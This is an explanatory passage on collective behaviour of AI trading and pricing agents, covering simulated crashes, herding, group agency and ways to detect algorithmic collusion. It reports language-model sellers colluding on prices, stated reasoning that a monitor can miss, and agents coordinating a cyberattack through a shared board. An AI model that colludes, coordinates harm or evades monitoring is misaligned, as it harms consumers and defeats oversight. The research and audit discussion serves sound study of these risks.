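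Timing matters as much as the amount sold. Suppose 400 agents own ten shares each, and buyers will take 500 shares a minute near the current price. If the agents sell over eight minutes, all 4,000 shares find buyers. If they all sell within one minute, 3,500 shares are left over, and the price has to fall until somebody wants them. Similar agents can easily sell at the same time if they check the market at the same intervals, because each decides before it can see the effect of the others' sales. The three firms in the quantity game overshot for the same reason when they all adjusted their output at once.

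Similar agents' mistakes also don't cancel out. If each of the 400 agents independently bought or sold one share at random, purchases and sales would typically differ by only about 20 shares, the square root of 400. If all 400 applied the same rule to the same news, the difference would be 400 shares.

### Traders that run on language models

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests this loop with decisions made by language models. Wang and Saxena first measured how three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) managed a single investment, then put hundreds of agents that made the same kinds of decisions into a simulated market. This gives a better idea of how such agents would behave than inventing a trading rule for them, although the agents did not learn from the crashes they caused.

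In the runs where no attacker fed the agents false information, the simulated market started with a fall of 9.2 percent, about as large as the 2010 crash. With 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell, the fall grew to 17.3 percent. If the agents reacted in proportion to price changes, this would correspond to a *g* of about 0.47, so each 1 percent fall would have led to a further fall of nearly half a percent.

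The choice of model matters because the loop depends on agents selling when the price falls. An agent that ignores price changes adds nothing to *g*, and one that buys after a fall reduces it. A market with thousands of agents could therefore be more stable than one with a few hundred, if most of the thousands use a model that keeps its shares when the price falls.

Models that react differently to prices may still react the same way to news. All three models sold their whole investment after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In the simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

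Wang and Saxena cite several studies suggesting that such similarity is common. In one, ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In another, by Ross and colleagues, traders that had read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. Replacing a weak model with a better one could therefore make each agent's decisions more accurate on average but also expose the market more to a shared mistake.

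### Which safeguards stopped the simulated crashes?

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far too quickly, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered this pause. This result covers only crashes that began with false news, so it doesn't show how often agents would trigger the pause by merely reacting to falling prices.

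Two other safeguards prevented both the headline crashes and the extra fall in the runs without an attacker. One was an automatic halt that froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond. The other was a hard limit on losses that ordinary software enforced outside the model. Wang and Saxena obtained the same result in 15 variations of the simulation.

It makes sense that these controls work better outside the model, because an instruction in a prompt can prevent a sale only if the model follows it, and the order may already have gone out by the time the model has processed a warning. The design of a loss limit also matters, since one that makes all the agents sell at the same price would strengthen the loop. In 2010, many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price has dropped to a certain level. These orders protected each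 investor from a gradual decline, but in the crash they added to the selling. A limit that prevents agents from selling too much at once would weaken the loop.

Published designs for trading agents rarely include either safeguard. Of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, none described a halt that bypasses the language model. Code had been released for seven, and none of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a limit on investment size outside the model. These are academic designs, and none of the released code can place real orders, so commercial products may be better protected. Commercial agents are already in wide use. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

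The number of agents needed to cause a crash in the simulation doesn't apply to real stocks. Four hundred agents with small holdings would be unlikely to move the price of a heavily traded stock, but they might disrupt one with few buyers.

### Herding among agents that learn

An earlier simulation, described in *Stock price formation* (Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues, 2019), shows how imitation affects a market whose traders do learn. Its 500 agents traded one stock for the equivalent of about ten years. Each agent used one reinforcement-learning algorithm to forecast the price and another to decide its trades. The agents could base their forecasts on past prices or on their own estimates of the stock's value. They had 1,000 time steps to learn before the researchers reset their money and shares and began measuring.

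The researchers then made some of the agents copy the richest one. At each step, a copying agent placed the order that the richest agent had placed one step earlier, if it could. As the share of copying agents rose from zero to 80 percent, crashes, defined as price falls of more than 20 percent, became far more frequent. Trading volume also shrank, probably because agents have nobody to sell to when they are all trying to sell.

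Copying the least successful trader also made crashes much more common, and it bankrupted most of the agents. When agents copied the best trader, the bankruptcy rate stayed at around 23 percent no matter how many of them did it. An agent that considered only its risk of bankruptcy would have no reason to stop copying the best trader, even as the market became much less stable.

Crashes became rarer as Lussange and colleagues replaced more of the agents with ones that traded at random, and they almost disappeared once more than half the agents were random traders. Random traders place both buy and sell orders whatever the other agents are doing, so an agent that wants to sell is more likely to find a buyer.

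The researchers imposed the copying, so the experiment can't show whether learning agents would start imitating one another on their own. The number of crashes did rise sharply when more of the agents learned at twice the normal rate, or when all of them learned faster, although everyday price swings hardly changed. Faster learners may become more alike because they adjust to the same recent prices at the same time, but the study didn't test this explanation.

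### A cascade is not an objective

If the official account of the 2010 crash is right, no trader was trying to make the market collapse, so the crash meets the first condition of the working test for a collective objective. It fails the other two. The fast traders had traded in the same way on the three previous days without a crash, so ordinary starting points did not reliably lead to one. After a five-second pause, the price rose instead of resuming its fall, so if the market had an attractor that afternoon, it was the normal price.

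The crash was a cascade, a chain of reactions in which each makes the next one larger or more likely. A cascade can do enormous damage even if the group doesn't tend to restore any particular state. Wang and Saxena's result also fits this description. Their agents made an existing fall deeper, but that doesn't show they would push the price back down if somebody raised it.

The distinction matters when choosing an intervention. In 2010, a brief trading pause was followed by a recovery, whereas trained pricing programs usually return to their high price after a forced cut. Trading agents can also have collective objectives that a pause would not change, such as the cautious trading that kept profits high for the agents in Dou and colleagues' study.

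Repeated crashes are harder to classify, since an attractor can be a cycle. If prices in a herding market kept climbing and collapsing from almost any starting point, and resumed after every pause, the cycle would be a collective outcome that passes the test. The crash counts of Lussange and colleagues are compatible with such a cycle, but also with occasional accidents that become more frequent as more agents copy others.

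### When could a market stay down?

A low price could be an attractor if the crash causes a change that a price recovery doesn't reverse. Bankruptcy is the clearest example. Suppose ten funds own a stock with borrowed money. The stock's price settles at $60 plus $4 for every fund still in business, and each fund fails if the price drops below $80. With all ten in business, the price is $100. If a burst of selling pushes it down to $85, every fund survives and the price returns to $100. If it reaches $79, all ten funds fail and the price settles at $60. Even if buying then pushed it up to $90 for an hour, it would fall back to $60 because the funds would still be gone.

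This market has two stable states, and a large enough shock moves it from one to the other. The depressed state is in no fund's interest, yet the market returns to it after a disturbance. Whether that state also meets the second condition depends on how easily ordinary events push the price below $80. If the funds borrowed more and failed at $95, a much smaller shock would cause the crash.

Paulin and colleagues modelled the main features of this example, with funds that borrow, own overlapping sets of shares and can default. They found that the danger depends strongly on how the funds manage their borrowing and on which funds own the same shares. More similar portfolios sometimes even made the system more stable. Their results also suggest that precautions may work better than reactions during a crash, because distress spreads so quickly. But a wave of defaults doesn't prove that there is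 a depressed attractor, because new investors might buy the shares cheaply and bring the price back up, as happened within minutes in 2010.

Learning could keep a market down even if no agent went bankrupt. An agent that lost money by buying during a crash might rarely buy again, just as pricing programs can get locked into a price. If most of the other agents had also stopped buying, an agent that tried again would be almost the only buyer while others sold, and would probably lose money again.

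To test this, an experimenter could let a simulated market crash and then place enough buy orders to restore the normal price for a while. If the price stayed up after the extra orders stopped, the low price was not an attractor. If it fell again, the experimenter could repeat the test with the agents' estimates reset to their values before the crash. If the price then stayed up, that would suggest that what the agents had learned caused it to fall the first time the orders stopped.

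## When is a group of agents itself an agent with a goal?

A market that keeps returning to a depressed price has an attractor, but few people would call it an agent that wants low prices. People do readily say that a company wants to expand or that a government wants a treaty. Philosophers and AI researchers use two standards to decide when these descriptions are justified. Under the stricter standard, the group must have something like beliefs and goals of its own. The behavioral standard is met if treating the group as a rational agent correctly predicts what it does.

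### Beliefs that no member holds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the stricter standard in a 2011 book. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have representational states (beliefs), motivational states (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process these states and act on them. They argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet all three conditions.

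A group can even have beliefs that none of its members holds. Suppose a board of three directors will raise a price only if demand is strong, costs have risen and rivals are likely to follow. Each director doubts a different one of these claims, so each opposes the increase. But two directors accept each claim. If the board votes on the claims one at a time and acts on the results, it will raise the price, which all three directors think is a mistake. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites formal results showing that a group may be unable to stay rational if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that same question.

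List argues that we have a provisional reason to believe something is an agent if we cannot explain what it does without treating it as one. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. Coordination alone is not enough either, and List argues that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they share an intention.

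Others think that even a firm has no real intentions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts Velasquez's objection that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. Velasquez holds that intentions can exist only in conscious minds, which only individuals have, so a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. List's conditions don't mention consciousness. He thinks biological, electronic and social systems can all be agents if they have states that function as beliefs and goals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an intention needs a conscious mind, which can't be settled by studying how groups behave.

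Two pricing programs would have trouble meeting List's conditions. Each program has a table that represents its own expected earnings, and its tendency to choose the highest entry works somewhat like a goal. But neither program stores an estimate of joint profit, and the pair has no procedure like the board's vote for forming a shared view. Anyone who argues that the pair's beliefs are spread across both tables would have to say what each entry represents.

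The stricter standard matters most when people want to assign responsibility. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose sinking in 1987 killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppy procedures throughout the ferry company, but the law did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. Theorists of group agency often argue that the company itself should be held responsible in such cases. List adds that moral agency requires more than beliefs and goals, so a successful prediction about a group would not by itself show that it deserves blame.

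### Capabilities and goals that emerge

The behavioral standard comes from Daniel Dennett, who proposed that a system has intentions if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it does. List treats such predictive success as evidence of agency, while Dennett thinks agency consists in it. Jørgensen and colleagues apply a behavioral standard to groups, which can meet it without a leader or a shared objective. Their examples of groups that might count include an improvising jazz ensemble, a school of fish avoiding a predator, and a market of buyers and sellers.

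*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A group has an emergent capability when it can do something that no member can do alone. It has an emergent goal when that goal helps predict the group's behavior but not any member's. A termite colony has both. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it would be unreasonable to model it as trying to, but the colony builds mounds proficiently and the goal of building one predicts its behavior well.

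A group of agents can have a collective capability without a collective goal. Hammond and colleagues describe narrow AI systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesize chemicals. Together, these systems might be able to design dangerous compounds without having that goal. In another hypothetical example, the moderation bots of a social network each try only to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content. If the bots systematically shifted users' political views, doing so could be an emergent goal of the group. But a side effect can also be systematic, so we would need evidence that ascribing this goal to the group predicts what the bots do next.

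Real examples are scarce. Hammond and colleagues mention a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination. But in 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models. In August 2026, the research organization METR reported that agents run by OpenAI had coordinated a cyberattack through a shared message board the month before. In that case, though, the participating agents themselves represented the shared aim.

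### Two models that have to agree

Jørgensen and colleagues make "predicts" precise using a causal abstraction, a simpler model that predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. The detailed model describes how each member of the group chooses its policy in response to the others and to the environment. The simpler model replaces some or all of the members with one decision-maker whose utility function gives every outcome a score.

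Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns an outcome of the detailed model into an outcome of the simpler one. The other, written ω, does the same for interventions. For every permitted intervention *y*, the models must satisfy

τ(outcome of the detailed model after *y*) = outcome of the simpler model after ω(*y*).

If the outcomes are random, their probabilities must match. The models must also agree when nobody intervenes.

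The two firms that choose quantities are a useful test case, although Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss them. The simpler model is a single decision-maker that chooses both outputs to maximize the potential φ. As we saw earlier, both models give (4, 4), or (3, 3) if the 12 in the profit formula falls to 9. If only firm 1 pays a tax of 3 per unit, the firms move to (2, 5), and so does the peak of φ after we subtract the tax. For changes of this kind, then, the rivals behave exactly like one agent that maximizes φ, although neither firm has that goal.

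Two agents with the same goal can fail the test. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two separate agents can also settle on both choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes and the simpler model only one, so the pair is not a collective agent that maximizes the shared payoff.

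The result changes if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the pair passes. Whether a group counts as an agent can therefore depend on how its members make decisions, even if their goals and available actions stay the same.

### How an actor and a critic pursue a reward together

Actor-critic learning, the family of methods that Frick's pricing agents used, gives the clearest example of a goal that belongs only to the whole system. In the one-step version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyze, the actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the chance of a reward. The critic tries only to predict the reward for each action accurately. The actor tries only to get a high prediction from the critic, so neither tries to maximize the reward itself.

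Suppose a robot receives a reward 90 percent of the time in a red room and 20 percent of the time in a blue one. Action A takes it to the red room with probability 0.8, and action B with probability 0.3. An accurate critic predicts 0.76 for A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.41 for B, so the actor chooses A. If an experimenter swaps the rooms' rewards, the critic's predictions become 0.34 for A and 0.69 for B, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that maximized the reward directly would make the same choices.

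Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all reward probabilities and all effects of the actions on the state. Their simpler model leaves out the critic. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that such a model could replace the two-part system, but had not explained why. The proof also resolves the puzzle of why the whole system has an incentive to influence the state when a standard test, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither does. The whole system has this incentive because it obtains the reward by influencing the state.

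The match depends on the critic being free to adjust. If the experimenter froze the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing A and receive a reward 34 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. The system therefore pursues the reward only under some interventions. This is consistent with the theorem, because the simpler model contains no critic and so cannot represent freezing one.

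### Can a country count as one agent?

Exact matches are probably rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes to behaving like an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, *q_c*, and citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

*a_ci* *q_c* − *b_ci* *q_c*² − *d_ci* *Q*²,

where *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries. The first term is the citizen's benefit from polluting, the second makes that benefit level off, and the third is the harm from global pollution. An intervention lowers *a_ci* for some citizens, as a tax or a public campaign might.

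In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among them. The simpler model has only five players, the countries, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utilities. The researchers then tested its predictions on 500 new interventions, comparing them with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without an intervention.

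| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the simpler model assumes, so a perfect match was possible. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation.

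Under the median rule, each country chooses the median of the levels its citizens vote for. This is a more demanding test because no exact country utility is known in advance and the median voter can change after an intervention. Treating each country as an agent still removed most of the error.

Under the third rule, each country picks one citizen at random as dictator and follows that person's preferences. Pollution then depends heavily on who is picked, and neither the network nor the baseline is given that information. If we knew the dictators, we could predict pollution exactly by treating each country as an agent with its dictator's utility. So the countries have no stable goal from one draw to the next, but they don't behave irrationally.

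The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simple assumptions over realistic ones. Its citizens always reach an equilibrium, but groups that are still learning may not. Because the framework describes equilibria, it does not naturally cover learners whose strategies keep circling, as they can in matching pennies.

### Which goal, and whose?

Even after we exclude a constant utility, which fits any behavior, many other utilities usually fit a group's behavior. In the quantity game, someone who saw only changes in demand could not tell whether the firms were jointly maximizing φ or aiming for a fixed share of demand each. Both goals predict (4, 4) when the demand number is 12 and (3, 3) when it is 9. Taxing only one firm would distinguish the two goals, because the firms then move to unequal outputs. But other utilities would still fit all three observations, including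 any that rank the outcomes in the same order as φ. Researchers who try to infer an individual agent's reward from its behavior face the same problem.

It also came up in the voting experiment. A country's behavior depends only on the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B*, where *A*, *B* and *D* are its weights on the three terms, and one observed outcome gives only one equation for the two unknowns. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore assumed that interventions change *A*/*B* and leave *D*/*B* alone. This is provably correct for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, but for the median rule the low error supports the assumption without proving it.

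The answer also depends on what we include in the group and which interventions we allow. If we treat the critic as part of the system, we get an agent that seeks reward, but if we treat it as part of the environment, we get an actor that seeks the critic's approval. The definition doesn't specify which grouping is correct. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such choices to the context, which is reasonable for a predictive tool. But a claim about a collective goal is then incomplete until somebody states the members, the permitted interventions and the accuracy required.

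It can be easier to show that a group is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose policy differs in at least two situations, if three conditions hold:

1. No member ever changes its policy in response to anything else in the model.
2. The simpler model keeps every difference in what the members observe.
3. Every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model.

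This is because a group whose members never change their rules cannot change its own. The second condition is needed because a simpler model can make a fixed rule look as if it has changed. Suppose a program always charges 5 when demand is low and 8 when it is high. If the simpler model recorded only that the shop was open, but not the level of demand, a shift from mostly low to mostly high demand would look like a new policy, even though the program was still following the same rule.

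This could help with safety methods such as AI debate, in which two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate may fail if the two systems come to pursue a shared goal, so ruling that out would be valuable. But the theorem does not apply to debaters that adapt to each other, so it cannot show whether they have formed a collective agent.

### Would "a cartel" predict two pricing programs?

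The same questions can be put to the pair of Q-learning programs in the market of Calvano and colleagues. What follows is a thought experiment, with prices calculated from that market's demand formula. Suppose both programs have settled at 1.775, and the cost of each unit then rises from 1 to 1.20. An observer might have described the pair in several ways:

| Ascribed goal | Price at a cost of 1 | Price at a cost of 1.20 |
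|---|---|---|
| Maximize joint profit | 1.925 | 1.984 |
| Stay two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price | 1.775 | 1.873 |
| Keep the same margin over cost | 1.775 | 1.975 |
| Keep the same price | 1.775 | 1.775 |
| No collective goal (Nash price) | 1.473 | 1.650 |

A cartel that maximized joint profit would have charged 1.925 rather than the original 1.775, so describing the sellers as such a cartel gets the price level wrong. The description could still be right about how they respond to a cost increase of 0.20. A perfect cartel would raise its price by only 0.06, while competing sellers would raise theirs by 0.18. The three goals that fit the original price imply increases ranging from zero to the full 0.20.

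If learning were switched off, the programs would follow their old tables and stay at 1.775. "Keep the same price" would then predict their behavior correctly, but by the theorem above the pair would not be a non-trivial agent. If the programs kept learning but had stopped exploring, the lower profit would reduce their estimates for 1.775, and each would eventually switch to the price with the best remaining estimate. That estimate might be outdated, and the new price might not raise joint profit.

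If the owners retrained both programs from scratch after every change, the cartel description would be more accurate. Retrained programs would probably end above the new Nash price, as they did in most of the markets that Calvano and colleagues tried. But a joint-profit maximizer would have a profit gain of 100 percent in every market, and the programs' average gain was always lower. The description therefore correctly predicts prices above the Nash level but overestimates the profit gain, by a margin that varies from market to market.

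When a new rival enters the market, we can't predict prices by assuming "a cartel maximizing joint profit" until we say who belongs to the cartel. If the two original sellers formed a cartel against the newcomer, they would cut their price from 1.925 to about 1.54, and the newcomer would charge about 1.43. If all three formed a cartel, they would charge 2.00. If nobody cooperated, they would charge 1.37.

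The trained programs could not act on any of these plans without further learning, because their tables have no entries for a third seller's price. In the 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, just replacing one partner brought prices down sharply. A joint-profit goal therefore describes the two trained programs poorly. It better describes, though still roughly, a larger system that includes the training process and perhaps the owners who decide when to run it again.

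## How can a collective objective be detected?

Inspecting agents one by one can miss a collective objective because the outcome may not appear in any agent's reward, prompt or plan. For example, each Q-learning program's table holds estimates of that program's own profit, and the prompts of the Llama 3 agents that always ended up using the name M did not mention a population or any advantage of M.

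Language models seem to offer a way around this problem, because they can write out their reasoning before they act. If several agents deliberately keep prices high, a monitor might find that intention in the text.

### Does stated reasoning reveal collusion?

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined the written reasoning of nine language models in the logit market of Calvano and colleagues. Two or three copies of the same model set prices for 300 rounds. Every prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, and one version added that a lower price may increase sales.

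The study's main measure, structural faithfulness, compares what an agent says influences its decisions with what actually does. In the two-seller markets, another language model read the reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". Claims that appeared in at least five rounds formed one network. Statistical tests of whether one variable's past values help predict another formed a second. Let *J* be the share of all links that appear in both networks, and φ the share of these common links that point the same way in both. The score is

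*C* = (1 + 3*J* + 2φ)/6.

GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.94, with *J* = 0.917 and φ = 0.935. When there were three sellers, Lee and Park used a simpler method, comparing the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped predict that agent's own.

They also measured an intent gap between the agent's reasoning and its prices. They searched for certain words to label each round's reasoning competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labeled the agent's price competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if it was close. The gap is 0 if the two sets of labels have the same proportions and 1 if they have no labels in common.

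Four models had positive profit gains in the reported results:

| Model | Profit gain, two sellers (reported) | Profit gain, two sellers (corrected) | Profit gain, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 79% | 36% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 30% | 27% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 8% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
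| Mistral 7B | 18% | −14% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The correction is necessary because the paper's two-seller benchmarks don't match its own prices. The paper uses profits of 0.183 and 0.316 for the Nash and monopoly prices, but those prices earn each seller about 0.223 and 0.337. Sellers charging the Nash price would therefore score 30 percent, and sellers charging the monopoly price would score 116 percent, which is also the highest score in the data. The three-seller benchmarks are nearly right. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the models, but it makes Haiku's two-seller markets look almost competitive. It also undermines the paper's finding that collusion weakened for all three proprietary models when a third seller joined.

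Structural faithfulness did not correlate significantly with collusive pricing. Across the nine models with two sellers, the rank correlation was −0.30, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). Across the 48 three-seller runs, the correlation was 0.25 (*p* = 0.083). Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is a reason not to expect one. A seller that explains "I cut my price because my rival did" and one that explains "I kept my price high because my rival did" both name the same link between the rival's price and their own, and both may be completely honest.

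Stable prices also make detection harder. In one three-seller run, the Sonnet agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. If a price hardly moves, past prices can't help predict its changes, so an agent's truthful claim that it watches its rivals may look false. The intent measure has a similar weakness because it counts two sellers that both keep charging the monopoly price as neutral.

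Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning alone is not enough. Their results support this, but they did not test how often such a monitor would catch collusion. The Claude agents wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a monitor could have noticed them. The open-source models' reasoning contained no cooperative language, yet Mistral's three-seller markets earned slightly more than the Nash profit, so a search for such language would have missed them. Such a search can also raise false alarms. In Lee's experiment with four vendors, DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars far more often than Claude agents, although DeepSeek's markets were much less profitable.

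### What can prices alone show?

With outcome data only, the most direct test compares prices with a competitive benchmark. Calculating the benchmark requires knowing costs and demand, and a mistake about either can produce the wrong answer. Suppose the unit cost in the logit market rises from 1 to 1.20 for both sellers, as in the earlier thought experiment, but the investigator doesn't know. The new competitive price, 1.650, has a collusion index of 0.39 against the old benchmark, which is a false positive. A benchmark that is too high makes markups look smaller than they are, as happened when Keppo and colleagues compared markets of three to five sellers with the Nash price for two.

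A price-variance screen avoids this calculation by looking for unusually stable prices, on the theory that a cartel passes on less of a cost change than competitors do. If costs in the same example kept moving between the two levels, competitive prices would vary three times as much as a perfect cartel's.

A screen for stable prices can miss collusion, because high prices aren't always stable. Two colluding sellers that kept a constant margin over cost would pass on any cost change in full, and so look even more competitive than real competitors. Over a third of the Q-learning pairs in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment settled into price cycles, which the screen would also miss. Competitors with steady costs and demand would have steady prices, so the screen would wrongly flag them.

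Investigators can also compare each market with its own past, looking for a break in prices or margins when sellers adopt pricing software, as the study of German gas stations did. If wholesale costs rise at the same time, comparing the market with similar ones where nobody adopted the software can separate the two effects. This doesn't work if the cost increase led sellers to adopt the software in some markets and not others. Slow learning can also cause a false negative. The profits of Frick's agents fell toward the Nash level before they rose, so a comparison of the months just before and after adoption could have missed the eventual increase.

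### An audit based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that measures a seller's regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned against the prices its rivals actually charged. The test doesn't require a competitive price benchmark or the pricing program's code.

The audit uses calibrated regret. For each price *p* that the seller charged, the auditor finds the single price *q* that would have been the best replacement in all the rounds where the seller charged *p*. Let *c* be the seller's unit cost, *T* the number of rounds, π_t(*p*) the probability with which the program chose *p* in round *t*, and *x_t*(*p*) the quantity it would have sold at that price. Then

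*R*(*c*) = Σ_p max_q (1/*T*) Σ_t π_t(*p*) [(*q* − *c*) *x_t*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*) *x_t*(*p*)].

If two sellers in the logit market always charge 1.775, each has a regret of about 0.031 per round, the extra profit it could have earned by charging about 1.60. If both always charge the Nash price, their regret is zero. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so the punishment that undercutting would have provoked doesn't reduce a seller's regret for charging a high price. Genuine and spurious collusion both lead to high regret.

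A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show why this isn't enough. Suppose each buyer values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1, and its rival always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

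Calibrated regret still allows sellers' prices to move together for innocent reasons. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

#### How the test works

In each round, the program has to log the probability it gave each price, the price it drew, and its sales. The log doesn't show what the program would have sold at other prices, so the auditor estimates this from the rounds when the program drew those prices. If the program draws a price with probability 0.05 and sells 0.4 units at that price, the auditor records 0.4/0.05 = 8 units for that price when the program draws it and zero when it draws another. These records average 0.4, the number of units the program sells when it charges that price.

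The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so it calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. It then adds a margin for estimation error, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice a chosen threshold *r*.

The original test required the program to try every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by assuming the highest possible sales at each untried price. Since a higher price can't increase sales, the seller could have sold at most as much at an untried price as it did at the nearest lower price the program tried. If the program tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. A seller therefore can't pass by avoiding the low prices that would show how much it could have earned.

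#### How much data it needs

Suppose there are *k* possible prices, the highest is *p̄*, and the program chooses each price it uses with a probability of at least π. For a chance of error of at most α, a sufficient number of rounds is

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) (*k* *p̄*/*r*)² (1/π + 1)².

The number of rounds required can be enormous. With 15 possible prices no higher than 1, each chosen with a probability of at least 1 percent, a threshold of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 17 billion rounds. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, the price of the average product on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, 17 billion rounds would take more than 300,000 years.

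More random pricing would reduce the number of rounds, but it is expensive. Even in this example, a program that reached the 1 percent minimum by choosing randomly among all the prices would have to do so in 15 percent of rounds. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need much less data. But a useful threshold might have to be lower than 0.05, since the pair charging 1.775 had a regret of only 0.031. The 2025 paper notes the problem and describes the audit as better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

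#### What passing means

With enough data, a seller whose worst-case regret is at most *r* passes with high probability, and a seller whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails with high probability. Passing therefore means that, for at least one plausible cost, the seller's prices were close to the best it could do with the information its own pricing revealed. The result applies only to the program's behavior during the audit, which might change later.

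If every seller had almost no calibrated regret at its true cost, their prices would approximate a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. A correlated equilibrium generalizes Nash equilibrium by allowing the sellers' prices to be correlated, but no seller can gain by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

Low calibrated regret in one seller is weaker evidence of competitive pricing than low calibrated regret in both. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the leader uses an algorithm with almost no calibrated regret, yet both sellers charge high prices. Auditing only the leader would give a false negative. Auditing the follower should reveal the problem, because the two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above the competitive level.

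An auditor who checks every seller can still miss collusion by using an incorrect cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but about 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would then pass without misreporting its cost, because its price would have been reasonable for a seller with higher costs.

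A seller can also fail the audit without colluding. A seller that never adjusts its price may have high regret just because its software is poor. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test can identify both bad algorithms and algorithms that learn collusive strategies, such as copying a rival's last move. A failed audit doesn't show which kind of algorithm the seller used.

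Changing costs could also cause false positives, because the audit assumes that a seller's cost stays the same. Suppose both sellers in the logit market always charge the competitive price, but their cost alternates between 1 and 1.20. An auditor who assumed a constant cost of 1.10 would find a regret of about 0.003. This is a tenth of the regret at 1.775, so it would matter mainly if the threshold were very strict or costs changed much more.

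### A protocol for testing the agents

Outcome data can show that prices are high, but they rarely show why. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data record how one particular group of algorithms behaves along its usual path, which is not enough to identify a mechanism. If an experimenter has copies of the agents, the tests from earlier sections can be run in this order:

1. **Choose the outcome.** Decide what would count as a collective objective and calculate the benchmark before looking at the results. Then train many groups from different starting points and record how many reach the outcome.
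2. **Freeze the agents and disturb them.** Switch off learning and exploration. Force one agent to lower its price for a round, and in a separate test force it to raise its price. Record whether the group returns and how the others respond.
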